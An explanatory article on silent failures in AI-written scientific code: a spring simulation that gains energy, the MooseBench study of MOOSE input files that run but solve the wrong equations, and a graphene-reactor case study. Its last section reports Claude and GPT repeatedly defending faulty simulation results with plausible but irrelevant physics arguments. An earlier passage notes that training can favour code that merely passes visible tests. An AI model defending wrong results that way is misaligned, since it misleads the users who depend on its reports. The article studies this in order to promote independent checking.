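# Why AI-written software still needs supervision: programs that run but give wrong results

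## How a program can run without errors and still be wrong

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Computer code is also text, and language models now write most kinds of software. They often work as coding agents, which read files and write, run and revise code with little step-by-step direction. Much of this software works. Some of it stops with an error message, so the user knows at once that something went wrong. Some of it finishes without an error message but gives a plausible, wrong result, which is called a silent failure. Silent failures are the main reason AI-written software still needs supervision by a person who sets the task, judges the result by independent checks, and corrects or rejects it.

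The AI systems that produce silent failures in late 2026 are strong. In 2023, GPT-4, then the leading model, failed most of about 50 computational physics problems at the level of a graduate take-home exam, according to Ali-Dib and Menou's *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs* (2023). By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). In October, the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long people need for them, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human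 Work* (2026) puts the newest models at about a working week. As these systems improve, people reasonably give them real work and have less reason to suspect that any particular result is wrong.

### Crashes, failed tests and silent failures

A program that tries to open a missing file crashes and shows an error message with the number of the line that failed. A coding agent can read that message and often fix the fault without help.

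Other programs run but fail a test. A test suite is a set of checks that automatically compare a program's output with the expected output. If a temperature converter turns 100 °C into 180 °F because the programmer forgot to add 32, a test that expects 212 catches the mistake, but only because somebody knew the right answer beforehand and thought to write it down.

In a silent failure, a program gives a wrong result without crashing, and no test covers the point where it goes wrong. An execution check tests only whether code runs, so every silent failure passes it. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of AI-written scripts for construction safety, measures how often a script runs without errors but breaks the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. A worker who uses such a script gets a wrong safety limit and no warning.

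Asking the agent to try again is weak protection. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. On 19 of the 50, GPT-5 handed in a fix on every run and every fix failed the project's tests. The wrong fixes for a given task also resembled one another far more than fixes for unrelated tasks did, so the model was repeating a misreading rather than slipping at random. (Mehta's name for this is "silent semantic failure". In those cases tests did exist, and they exposed the error once somebody ran them.)

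### A spring that gains energy

Take a mass on a spring, without friction. Pull it aside and let go, and it swings back and forth forever, always equally far. A simulation stores the position x and the velocity v and moves both forward in small steps of time, each of length h. In units where the mass and the stiffness of the spring equal 1, x changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate −x, because the spring pulls back harder the further it stretches. The simplest rule, Euler's method, multiplies each rate by h and adds the product to the old value:

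```
x_new = x + h*v
v_new = v - h*x
```

The energy of the mass is half of x² + v², and it ought to stay the same. That is a conservation law, a physical rule that a total, such as mass or energy, changes only by what enters or leaves. Put the new values into the sum, however, and it comes out as

(x + hv)² + (v − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

The cross terms, 2hxv and −2hxv, cancel, but the h² terms do not, so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². Roussel (2019), in *Symplectic integration methods*, derives the general factor, 1 + h²k/m, for a mass m and a stiffness k. With h = 0.01, 1 + h² is only 1.0001, but the increase compounds with every step. The figures below are for a mass that starts at rest at x = 1.

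| Steps | Oscillations | Energy, Euler's method | Width of swing, Euler's method | Energy, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.0% too high | 0.5% too wide | within 0.5% |
| 628 | 1 | 6.5% too high | 3.2% too wide | within 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10.5% too high | 5.1% too wide | within 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 2.7 times the true value | 65% too wide | within 0.5% |

A short animation of this program looks right. Few people would notice that the second swing is 3% wider than the first, and the arithmetic triggers no error message. A smaller step only delays the error. With h = 0.001, the energy is 10.5% too high at time 100 instead of time 10. In *Harmonic motion*, a lecture at Durham University, Krauss and Maitre tried steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds on a pendulum and concluded that the error shows up in any case if the pendulum runs long enough.

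The correction changes one line. The velocity update uses the new position in place of the old one:

```
x_new = x + h*v
v_new = v - h*x_new
```

The energy is still not exactly constant, but a close relative of it is: x² + v² + hxv has the same value after every step. To see why, write x′ and v′ for the new values. The second line of the program means that v′ + hx′ = v, so v′² + hx′v′ = v′v = v² − hx′v. The first line means that x′ − hv = x, so x′² − hx′v = x′x = x² + hxv. Add the two results and the new total equals the old one. The extra term hxv can never be larger than h/2 times x² + v², which for h = 0.01 is half a percent. The energy therefore wobbles inside a narrow band and cannot run away, however long the simulation lasts. (The corrected rule remains an approximation, and its oscillation runs very slightly fast.)

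The two versions are so alike that a programmer can write one while intending the other. In the Physics Forums thread *euler method for modeling simple harmonic oscillation*, a student was assigned to show that Euler's method gains energy, and could not understand why the swing did not grow. The program overwrote the position x and then used the new value to update the velocity v, so the student had written the corrected rule by accident. With the student's step of 0.04, Euler's method would have widened the swing by about 13% per oscillation, and the student noticed the missing growth because the course had taught them to expect it.

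Printing x² + v² every hundred steps would expose the faulty program in seconds, but only to someone who knows that this number should stay constant. Knowing that takes domain expertise, which is knowledge of the program's subject rather than skill in programming. Banning Euler's method outright would not replace that expertise. Krauss and Maitre point out in *Harmonic motion* that the method had worked well enough in two earlier problems, where its violations of conserved quantities were insignificant.

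### A wrong average

Even simple arithmetic can go wrong without causing an error message. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 spend an average of $90 and 990 spend an average of $10. To find the average spending per customer, a program takes the mean of the two group averages and gets (90 + 10)/2 = $50. The correct average is (10 × 90 + 990 × 10)/1,000 = $10.80, because the groups differ in size. The program adds and divides correctly, and $50 is a believable amount for a customer to spend, so the mistake is easy to miss.

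Multiplying the average by the number of customers reveals the error, since 1,000 customers at $50 each would have brought in $50,000 and the shop took $10,800. A test suite might miss it if the test data has two groups of equal size, because both formulas then give the same answer. $50 is the correct average of the two group averages, so whether the program is wrong depends on its specification, the statement of what it is meant to compute, including equations, inputs and conditions. A one-sentence request in everyday English often leaves part of the specification open, and the model then makes a choice the user may never see.

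### What a simulation consists of

A scientific simulation involves many more such choices. It is built around a differential equation, which gives the rate at which something changes in terms of its present state. The spring's two rates are a small example. Ali-Dib and Menou include a short sample program for another, the diffusion equation, which describes how heat or dye spreads along a line. The amount at each point rises if the neighbouring points hold more on average and falls if they hold less.

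A coefficient is a fixed number in the equation that sets the strength of an effect, here how fast the dye spreads. It is 1 in the sample, but for a real dye in water someone has to measure it or look it up. The program also needs an initial condition, which is the state at the start, and boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges. In the sample, nothing crosses either end, as in a sealed tube.

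If we replace that boundary condition with one that holds the amount of dye at zero at both ends, as if the tube opened into running water, the program still runs smoothly. By the end of the sample's thousand steps, the dye in the sealed tube has evened out to about 0.083 units everywhere, while the open tube has practically none left. Either curve would look plausible in a report. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of AI-assisted simulation, lists boundary conditions as one of four choices where a mistake can give a simulation that runs without error but has the wrong physics. The others are the governing equations, the way of dividing up space and time, and the settings of the solver (the part of the program that does the calculation).

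A computer cannot handle every point of a continuous line, so the program has to divide it up. The sample uses 256 points and time steps of 0.001. A solution has converged when a finer division no longer changes it noticeably. The spring under Euler's method had not converged at time 100, because a step of 0.01 gives 2.7 times the true energy there and a step of 0.001 gives 1.1 times. Many solvers also print "converged" when their internal calculations settle down, but it is easy to read too much into this message, which applies only to the equations as somebody typed them in. A solver can converge on a solution for an empty tube when the real tube was sealed and full of dye.

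### Verification and validation

A simulation needs two checks, which engineers call verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its stated equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the simulation's purpose.

The simulated spring that gains energy fails verification because the program solves its equations incorrectly. Once corrected, the program can pass verification and still describe a real spring poorly, because a real spring loses energy to friction and air resistance. The real mass stops moving within minutes, while the simulated one keeps oscillating. The frictionless equations may be good enough for the first few oscillations, but they are useless for designing a car's suspension. Nobody can therefore validate a model without saying what it is for.

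A wrong boundary condition can belong under either heading. If the specification describes a sealed tube but the code models an open one, verification should find the mismatch, for example by comparing the program's output with a reference solution (a trusted answer from an expert or an established program). If the tube in the laboratory is sealed but the specification describes an open one, the code will match the specification, so finding the error takes a measurement or a person who has seen the tube.

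### How models learn to write code

In the first of two main stages of learning to code, a language model is trained to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes public code. Ali-Dib and Menou chose well-documented, widely used software packages for their problems partly because models had probably been trained on many online examples of them. Prediction favours code that resembles what people usually write, such as Euler's method, which beginners learn first. Such code works for common tasks but can give wrong results when a task differs from them in some detail.

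The model then goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, often by whether the code passes its tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and models lag in those areas. When METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

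Training rewards a model only for what the tests check. Suppose a test compares the simulated spring with the exact solution after 100 steps and allows an error of 1%. Euler's method is off by about 0.5% at that point, so it passes and earns the same reward as the corrected rule, although its swing will be 65% too wide after 10,000 steps. Passing a good test usually takes correct code, which is why this training has worked so well, but the training also pushes models towards any code that passes the visible checks, whether or not it is correct. It is hard for anyone outside the companies that train the models to tell how much of any particular silent failure comes from that pressure.

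Mistakes in code that looks right are also hard to find by reading it. *MintEval*, a benchmark from October 2026, has models turn a plain-English trading strategy into a program, then runs the program to check whether it behaves like a reference program. Of 200 programs by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, 55 were silent failures, meaning they ran without errors but gave wrong results. An older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the programs by reading each instruction and the code without running anything, and it passed all 200. It did reject all seven programs in a separate check where the code was for a different strategy from the one in the instruction, so it could recognise the wrong strategy but missed mistakes in code for the right one. A stronger judge might have caught some of the 55, but in this test they were found only by running the programs and comparing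 them with the reference.

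## 220 simulation requests: how often code that runs solves the wrong equations

People found the mistakes in the *MintEval* trading programs only by running the programs and comparing the results. Some scientific simulations can be checked before they run, because their code lists the terms of the equations and a second program can compare that list with the intended one. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, used this method to measure how often language models write simulations that run but solve the wrong problem. They gave the same 220 requests to three models in May 2026 and to several more, including newer ones, in November. For the three May models, between 41% and 60% of the programs that ran did not match the expert's specification.

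### An input file that lists its own equations

The study used MOOSE, the Multiphysics Object Oriented Simulation Environment. It is free software, and Idaho National Laboratory's *MOOSE* page gives nuclear fuel and radiation transport among its uses. The laboratory started it in 2008 and opened the code to everyone in 2014, and it now has a large international user base, according to Giudicelli, Simon and Icenhour, in *Overview of the capabilities in the Multiphysics Object Oriented Simulation Environment (MOOSE)*. (A newcomer has also used it, with two AI assistants, to model a reactor that makes graphene.)

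MOOSE users specify the equations, boundary conditions and material properties, and MOOSE does the solving internally (Permann, Gaston and colleagues, 2019, *MOOSE*). The specifications go in a text file called the input file. A language model that writes this file doesn't write the solver, so it is unlikely to repeat the faulty calculation method that made the spring gain energy, but it has many chances to describe the wrong problem.

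One of the 220 requests concerns a substance that spreads through a square one metre wide, with a diffusivity (the coefficient for how fast it spreads) of 0.1 m²/s. The left edge stays at zero concentration. Through the right edge, 1 mole enters per square metre per second, and nothing crosses the top or bottom. The square starts empty and the simulation covers two seconds. The physics in a MOOSE input file for this request could look like this:

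```
[Kernels]
  [change_over_time]
    type = TimeDerivative
    variable = c
  []
  [spreading]
    type = MatDiffusion
    variable = c
    diffusivity = D
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [left_edge]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = c
    boundary = left
    value = 0
  []
  [right_edge]
    type = NeumannBC
    variable = c
    boundary = right
    value = 1
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [substance]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
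    prop_names = D
    prop_values = 0.1
  []
[]
```

Each entry under "Kernels" adds one term to the equation. TimeDerivative adds the rate at which the concentration c changes, and MatDiffusion adds the term for its spreading. MOOSE solves for the c that makes the terms sum to zero. (Strictly, it first multiplies every term by a set of test functions and integrates over the square, which gives the weak form of the equation, but each kernel still contributes one term.) Under "BCs" (boundary conditions), a Dirichlet condition fixes the concentration at an edge and a Neumann condition fixes the flow through it.

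The top and bottom edges do not appear. In a diffusion problem, MOOSE lets nothing through an edge that has no boundary condition, and *Example 1*, the simplest problem in its documentation, relies on this for its side walls. The rule saves typing, but a forgotten boundary condition can seal an edge without causing an error message.

Suppose a model writes `Diffusion` in place of `MatDiffusion` and leaves out the line below that names the diffusivity. `Diffusion` is a real MOOSE kernel, but it has no coefficient, which amounts to a diffusivity of 1. The material block still sets the diffusivity to 0.1, but nothing uses that value. The file runs, but after two seconds it gives a concentration of 0.99 moles per cubic metre at the right edge, where the correct value is 5.0.

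GPT-5.4 made a mistake of this sort on another request. It first listed the requirements, including a diffusion coefficient of 30, and then wrote an input file that set the coefficient to 1.

### Five ways to get one diffusion problem wrong

Song and colleagues show how little such mistakes disturb a simulation with a substance that spreads across a rectangle, 7 units by 4, with a round hole in the middle. The equation is

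∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c) + s

The left side is the rate at which the concentration changes at a point. On the right, the first term is the net amount that arrives by diffusion, where D can vary from place to place, and s is a source that adds the substance or a sink that removes it. Nothing crosses the wall of the hole, and the simulation starts from a given distribution. The paper then presents five versions of the problem, each with one change.

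If the wall of the hole absorbs the substance, material that should flow around the hole disappears into it. In the input file, this error is one extra boundary condition. Leaving out the source removes one kernel, and the simulation then spreads only what was there at the start or comes in at the edges. A third version gives D the same value everywhere, so regions that should slow the substance down don't. Solving for the steady state drops the term ∂c/∂t and produces the final, settled pattern, whatever moment the user wanted to see. The last version has the right equation but the wrong starting distribution.

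All five run and give a smooth, plausible picture, because each correctly solves some diffusion problem. Looking at the picture would not help much, especially if the plotting software scales the colours to each picture's own range, as it often does. A simulation with half the correct amount of substance can then look exactly like the correct one.

### The requests and the reference files

The 220 requests form the MooseBench benchmark. Nearly half are about heat conduction, and the others are about flow through porous material, the stretching and permanent deformation of solids, and the movement of boundaries between phases, such as solid and liquid. The requests are written in the language of the field, without MOOSE terms. One of the easiest is for the steady concentration through a thin membrane with concentration 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The largest describes a tube in which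 substance A turns into B and B into C, and needs ten terms, three unknowns and seven coefficients.

Song and colleagues wrote a reference input file for each request, sometimes by adapting a public MOOSE example. Their checker turns the reference and the model's file into two lists of terms, coefficients, materials, and boundary and initial conditions, and notes whether each problem is steady or changes over time. It then compares the lists item by item, without using a language model. Numbers must agree to one part in a million. An item can match, fail to match, or remain undecided, for instance because a coefficient is inside a formula that the checker cannot evaluate.

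The references also contained mistakes. In MOOSE, a positive reaction coefficient means that the substance is used up, but 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 references had the wrong sign, which swapped decay and production. The researchers corrected these terms and recomputed all results. About 15% of the references, which specialists had written, thus contained the kind of mistake the study looks for. The study did not test human MOOSE users on the same requests, so it does not show whether models make more of these mistakes than people do.

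### How many of the running programs were wrong

A file counted as running if MOOSE finished normally, began solving before any error appeared, or reported no error within two seconds. In May, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash received only the request and general instructions, and wrote the input file directly. In November, each model first made a structured list of the physics requested, then wrote the file from the request and its list. A fixed program also tidied the November files before the test, mainly by correcting parameter names, which helps files run.

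| Model | Method | Ran, of 220 | Definite mismatch | Undecided | Everything matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request only | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | request only | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | request only | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | own list first | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | own list first | 78 | 52 (67%) | 9 | 17 |
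| GPT-6 Luna | own list first | 110 | 73 (66%) | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol | own list first | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | own list first | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

The percentages are shares of the files that ran. (Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, managed only 9 and 8 running files, too few to say much.)

The 68% for GPT-6 Sol and the 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from different methods, so they are not evidence that Sonnet is the better model. Only GPT-5.4 appears under both methods. With its own list of requirements and the tidying program, 20 more of its files ran, but the share with a mismatch fell only from 59% to 57%. Writing down the requirements first did not solve the problem.

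GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra are easier to compare because they worked under the same conditions. Sol produced slightly more files that ran, 143 to Terra's 133, but Terra produced twice as many in which everything matched. Anyone who chose between them by counting crashes would have picked the wrong one for this job. The gap also shows how much the rate can differ between models released about a month apart. Terra is the cheaper of the two, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a fast, efficient model for high-volume work.

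One wrong number puts a file in the mismatch column. On a second score, which gives partial credit and weights each item by its importance, Sol and Terra are nearly level over all 220 requests, at 0.80 and 0.79 out of 1. So the typical wrong file from Sol had most of the physics right. But one wrong coefficient can still spoil the whole result, and users are less likely to suspect a file that is mostly right.

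The test for running was lenient, and some of these files would have crashed later, so they were not silent failures. Of the 348 files from May that passed, 272 ran to completion, and 39% to 56% of those had a mismatch, depending on the model. Requiring a complete run therefore removes very little of the problem. The study doesn't report this figure for the newer models.

### Wrong numbers and wrong edges

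The May models produced 180 running files with a definite mismatch. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. Only 30 had a missing, extra or incorrect term, and 24 had a wrong initial condition. The models usually chose the equation the request called for. Their errors were mostly in coefficients and boundary conditions, where general knowledge of physics helps less because the file has to follow the details of each request.

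The coefficient errors are surprising because the May prompt included an instruction, under the heading "CRITICAL", to copy every stated value exactly and never substitute 1.0 or another default. GPT-5.4 still had a wrong coefficient in 46 of its 66 mismatched files, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 40 of 55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a wrong coefficient in only 18 of 59, but got boundary conditions wrong in 33. Knowing where one model made mistakes would therefore have led a user to check the wrong part of another model's code.

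### How far off the answers were

A mismatch in the file need not matter if the simulation still gives the right temperature everywhere. Song and colleagues therefore picked 98 of the requests before any model had answered them, ran the three May models' files for these requests in MOOSE, and compared the results with those of the reference files at fixed points.

They measured the relative error. At each point, take the difference between the result and the reference, and square it. Add up the squares, take the square root, and divide by the same quantity for the reference alone:

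relative error = √(Σ(u − u_ref)²) / √(Σ u_ref²)

A result that is 1% too high everywhere has an error of 0.01. The error is 1 if the simulation gives zero everywhere or double the correct values, because in both cases the difference is as large as the correct answer. The error is 2 if every value has the right size but the wrong sign, as when a part that should warm by 10 degrees cools by 10. Where a problem had several unknowns, the authors used the largest error.

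Mismatches of this kind are seldom harmless. Among the 63 files with a definite mismatch that could be compared, the median error was 1.93, or 193%. Among the 48 in which everything matched, it was 0.000037, or about 0.004%. The error was above 1% in 56 of the 63, compared with 6 of the 48.

In a quarter of the mismatched files, the error was more than 18 times the size of the correct solution. Someone who knew roughly what answer to expect would reject many of these at a glance, but MOOSE does not provide that estimate.

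Two of the mismatched files still agreed with the reference to one part in a million. One described the stretching of an elastic bar by an equivalent diffusion equation, which was correct, so the checker had raised a false alarm. The other contained a real mistake, because it set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores. The mistake didn't affect the result because the concentration in that problem was the same everywhere, but the same file could have given a wrong answer with a different starting distribution.

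Of the six files that matched on every item and still differed from the reference solutions by more than 1%, four differed by 1% to 3%. The other two differed by about 100%, although their equations, coefficients and boundary conditions were correct. In both problems a reaction takes place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the models divided space into cells of 1 or 2 mm, and the experts' reference simulations used even coarser cells of 2.5 and 5 mm. Neither the models' simulations nor the experts' had converged, so the reference solutions don't show what the correct results are. The checker reads equations but does not test whether the cells are small enough, so it would also have passed the spring simulated with Euler's method.

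The three models produced 294 files for these requests, of which 120 could be compared with a reference solution. Of the rest, 92 failed to run through, 29 covered a different region or time span, 44 did not yield results that could be matched to the reference, and 9 had no reference solution. The checker was inconclusive for 9 of the 120. The rate of 56 out of 63 therefore covers only wrong files that finished and could be compared with the reference, and the rate for the others is unknown.

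After a first look at these results, the authors stopped counting a different starting guess as a mismatch. The change was reasonable, because a steady problem usually has the same solution whatever guess the solver starts from. It lowered the share of running files with a mismatch from 48% to 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 66% to 60% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It made little difference to the comparison of results. Under the old rule, 56 of 66 mismatched files would have been off by more than 1%.

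### Testing the checker

All the error rates depend on the checker, which might flag a harmless difference in style or miss a real change in the physics. Song and colleagues tested for both failures by altering their own reference files.

They first made 962 changes that don't affect the physics, such as renaming a variable, reordering the blocks, or splitting one diffusion term into two that add up to the original. The checker's verdict stayed the same in every case. A simpler comparison of the types and values of the objects in the two files raised a false alarm for 742 of the 962.

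The authors next made 1,313 changes that do alter the physics. They deleted or duplicated terms, doubled coefficients, reversed the sign of reactions, and made steady problems transient (changing over time) or transient ones steady. The checker accepted none of these changes. It flagged 1,286 of them (98%) at the item that had changed and marked 9 as undecided. In the other 18, the deletion left no equation to reconstruct.

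The authors also ran some of the modified files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites gave the same results as before. Of the 80 harmful changes they could compare, 75 altered the result and 5 made no difference at the points they sampled.

These runs are the most valuable part of the test because MOOSE doesn't use the checker's table, which states which term each MOOSE kernel adds. The checker reads both the reference and the model's file with that table, so an error in an entry could affect both sides and cancel out. The MOOSE results are independent evidence that the entries are right. The test is still limited, because each altered file contained only one change, chosen by the people who built the checker, and files from language models are messier. But since the checker passed, it is unlikely that most of the mismatches it reported were false.

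### One attempt, without reasoning, on one platform

The comparison is strict and probably counts some correct files as wrong. A file that uses millimetres where the reference uses metres counts as a mismatch, as does one that sets up the problem as a mirror image. The comparison of results cannot show how common this is, because a file in other units covers a numerically different region and would have been excluded. A request in plain language can also have more than one reasonable reading, and the reference contains only one. However, only 7 of the 180 mismatched files from May differed solely in the region or the time span.

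MOOSE may make the task harder, because it is a specialised format with far less public code to learn from than a language such as Python. In May, more than a third of the 660 files didn't start to run properly, which suggests that the models didn't know the format well. The percentages don't necessarily apply to simulations in general.

The models also had a single attempt, with no manual to consult and no chance to run the file and correct it. Coding agents normally have all of this. *MOOSEnger* (2026), an agent system from Idaho National Laboratory, gives a model such tools. In a test that checked both the equations and the accuracy of the solution, the system succeeded on 8 of 10 problems. In both failures the file described the right physics but did not run properly, so the user would at least have known about them. Ten problems are too few to establish a rate, but the result makes it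 likely that a good agent would do much better than the table above. Running a file again and again does not by itself reveal a wrong coefficient, however. (The authors also gave the models one round of repair with the checker's report in hand, which helped some of them and harmed others.)

In the November tests, OpenAI's models had extended reasoning switched off, so they answered at once instead of working through the problem first. OpenAI sells these models with several levels of reasoning and reports its own results for Terra at medium and maximum effort. Extra reasoning ought to help a model copy seven coefficients correctly and then check them, but the study did not measure how much.

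The study also left out the strongest models. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes Sol and Luna as mid-priced and lower-tier models, below GPT-6 Astra. By November there was also a better Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says it comes close to Astra on coding and professional work. The only Anthropic model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the May round. Terra's 30% suggests that better models could lower the rate a lot, but they may not bring it to zero. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer and stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, still produced silent failures in more than a quarter of its trading programs.

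## A newcomer builds a reactor model with two AI assistants

A person who works with a coding agent can look at each result and ask for changes, so more errors should surface than in the 220-request test. *False Summit and Silent Drift*, by Chi-Chun Chiang and Shih-Ming He, describes one such case. In April and May 2026, a researcher with an undergraduate background in electrical engineering used GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a reactor that grows graphene. The researcher knew some Python and C, but had taken no courses in heat transfer or fluid flow and had never used MOOSE. The simulation eventually worked, but several wrong versions ran smoothly before then, and the assistants defended some of them with physical explanations.

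### The reactor and the six stages

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. To grow it, engineers pass a gas containing a little methane over copper foil in a hot tube. Methane leaves carbon on the copper, and hydrogen in the gas removes some of it, a process called etching. The simulated tube is 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide, and the pressure inside is about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas enters at 300 K, heats to 1,273 K in the middle and cools back to 300 K at the outlet. Its density falls to about a quarter of its inlet value as it heats.

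The researcher tried three ways of building the model. The first was a single prompt asking for the whole simulation, and none of the resulting files converged. The second built the model in six stages, one piece of physics at a time. The third used the same stages and added four instructions taken from published research, for example that hydrogen takes part in both growth and etching. Each stage had a numerical criterion fixed in advance, and an assistant's explanation did not count as evidence of meeting it.

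| Stage | What it adds | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane | Same methane fraction everywhere if nothing reacts |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up as much as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane in the expanding gas | Mass conserved within 1%, and still no methane loss without a reaction |
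| 6 | Reactions on the copper | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane in and out equal within 0.3%, stage 5 result returns if the reaction is off |

A newcomer can apply these criteria without any intuition for what the result should look like, but writing them is harder. For instance, the factor of two in stage 3 holds for a round tube. The simulations were flat, two-dimensional slices, which behave like the gap between two plates, where the factor is 1.5.

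### Methane that disappears without a reaction

Methane makes up a fraction Y of the gas by mass, and the gas has density ρ and velocity u. The mass of methane that crosses one square metre per second is therefore ρuY. The symbol ∇· means the amount that leaves a small region minus the amount that enters, so the methane equation needs the term ∇·(ρuY). Without the published instructions, both assistants left out the density and wrote ∇·(uY).

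If the density is the same everywhere, this makes no difference to how the flow carries methane. In the reactor it makes a large one. The same mass of gas has to pass every point along the tube, so when the density falls by a factor of 1,273/300, or 4.24, the gas must speed up from 3.45 to 14.6 m/s. The product ρu stays the same, and with the correct term a constant Y of 0.0025 balances. The wrong term makes the program balance uY instead. If we leave out diffusion, that means

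3.45 × 0.0025 = 14.6 × Y

and Y comes out as 0.00059 in the hot zone. Three quarters of the methane fraction has gone, although nothing has consumed any methane.

The product rule shows where it went:

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u

The first term on the right carries methane along with the gas. The second term is zero only if the gas does not expand. The documentation of Notus, another flow simulator, includes the same second term but drops it for incompressible flow. In the reactor, ∇·u is about 100 per second in the heated zone, and the second term acts like a chemical reaction that destroys methane wherever the gas is expanding.

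This is hard to spot because methane should disappear in exactly the part of the tube where the copper is. In one faulty version, the methane fraction dipped by 0.7% around the foil. In another, it fell to 27% of its inlet value. In their main text, Chiang and He attribute the larger loss to a variant in which the flow term had practically gone and diffusion dominated. In their appendix, they attribute it to ∇·(uY) itself. The arithmetic above fits the appendix better, since diffusion only evens out differences and cannot use up methane.

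Running the model with the reactions switched off exposes the error. Nothing in the tube can then consume methane, so Y must be 0.0025 everywhere, and any dip is a mistake in the transport equation, however good the explanation for it. Chiang and He allow a variation of at most 0.01%. The comparison should cover the whole tube, because the gas is back at 300 K when it leaves. In the simple calculation, its speed returns to 3.45 m/s and its methane fraction to 0.0025, so comparing only the two ends would miss the error.

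MOOSE's *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection* (2022), the documentation page for the component both assistants had chosen, lists no setting for density. Both tried to set a density anyway during the repair, and MOOSE rejected the input. One of Claude's workarounds then caused a 4.4% error in mass conservation. The component produces the right term if its variable is the mass of methane per cubic metre, which is ρY, and one of the test files on the same page uses it for a concentration in a fluid of varying density. The assistants had given it a mass fraction instead. With ρY as the conserved quantity, the false loss fell below 0.01%.

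### A foil covered in half a second

The second group of errors came in stage 6, after the transport equation was right. Let θ be the fraction of the copper that graphene covers. It changes at the rate

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

where J_dep is the carbon deposited per square metre per second, J_etch is the carbon removed, and Γ is the carbon in one complete layer. J_dep has to contain a factor (1 − θ), because growth needs bare copper and slows down as the foil fills up. J_etch has to contain θ, because hydrogen can only remove graphene that is already there. In the corrected model, growth and etching balance when 95% of the foil is covered.

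Claude produced three wrong versions, all with the published instructions in its prompt. The first left out the factor (1 − θ) and etching. The second placed the reaction on an internal surface, where MOOSE ignored it. That version also used the methane fraction at the inlet instead of the value next to the copper, and gave carbon a molar mass of 12 kg per mole, a thousand times too high. In the third, the formula for gas density was inverted, and graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second. Even this version converged, with coverage between 0 and 1 and an almost exact mass balance.

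When the researcher questioned the results, Claude defended them by citing the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the flow brings in fresh material. Claude argued that this number was far below 1 in the reactor, so the results were to be expected. When the researcher asked again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the argument. The third time, it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion.

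The argument was persuasive partly because its premise is true. New methane arrives much faster than the copper uses it, and even in the corrected model the reaction uses less than 0.1% of the supply. A nearly constant methane level is therefore normal, but it would also appear in a model with missing terms or one where the reaction does nothing, so it isn't evidence for any of them. It also doesn't explain a full foil after half a second. GPT used the same argument, both with and without the published instructions, to defend models in which mistakes in the density formula had reduced the reaction to almost nothing. In one of those cases, a test with an artificially thick piece of copper revealed the mistake.

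The mass balance was no better as evidence, because the stage 6 criterion compares the methane entering with the methane leaving and allows a difference of 0.3%, which a model with no reaction passes easily. A count that included the carbon on the foil would have been more useful. One complete layer contains 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre. To build it in half a second, the copper would have to take about 13% of the methane that entered the tube in that time, so the foil could not have filled up that fast without lowering the methane level. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) also reports simulations of underground CO₂ storage that passed physics checks but differed from the problem description or the reference results.

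Chiang and He recommend an even simpler check, which is to estimate the growth time before looking at the simulation. Divide the carbon in a full layer by the rate of deposition. With the values from GPT's final models, this gives

6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 880 seconds

or about 15 minutes. The paper puts the expected time closer to 100 seconds and says that coverage was roughly 200 times too fast. The rates it reports for Claude's corrected model imply about 1,700 seconds, so the real factor may well be in the thousands. For the check this hardly matters, because Chiang and He would reject any result more than ten times faster than the estimate. The faulty model fails by a wide margin whichever value one takes.

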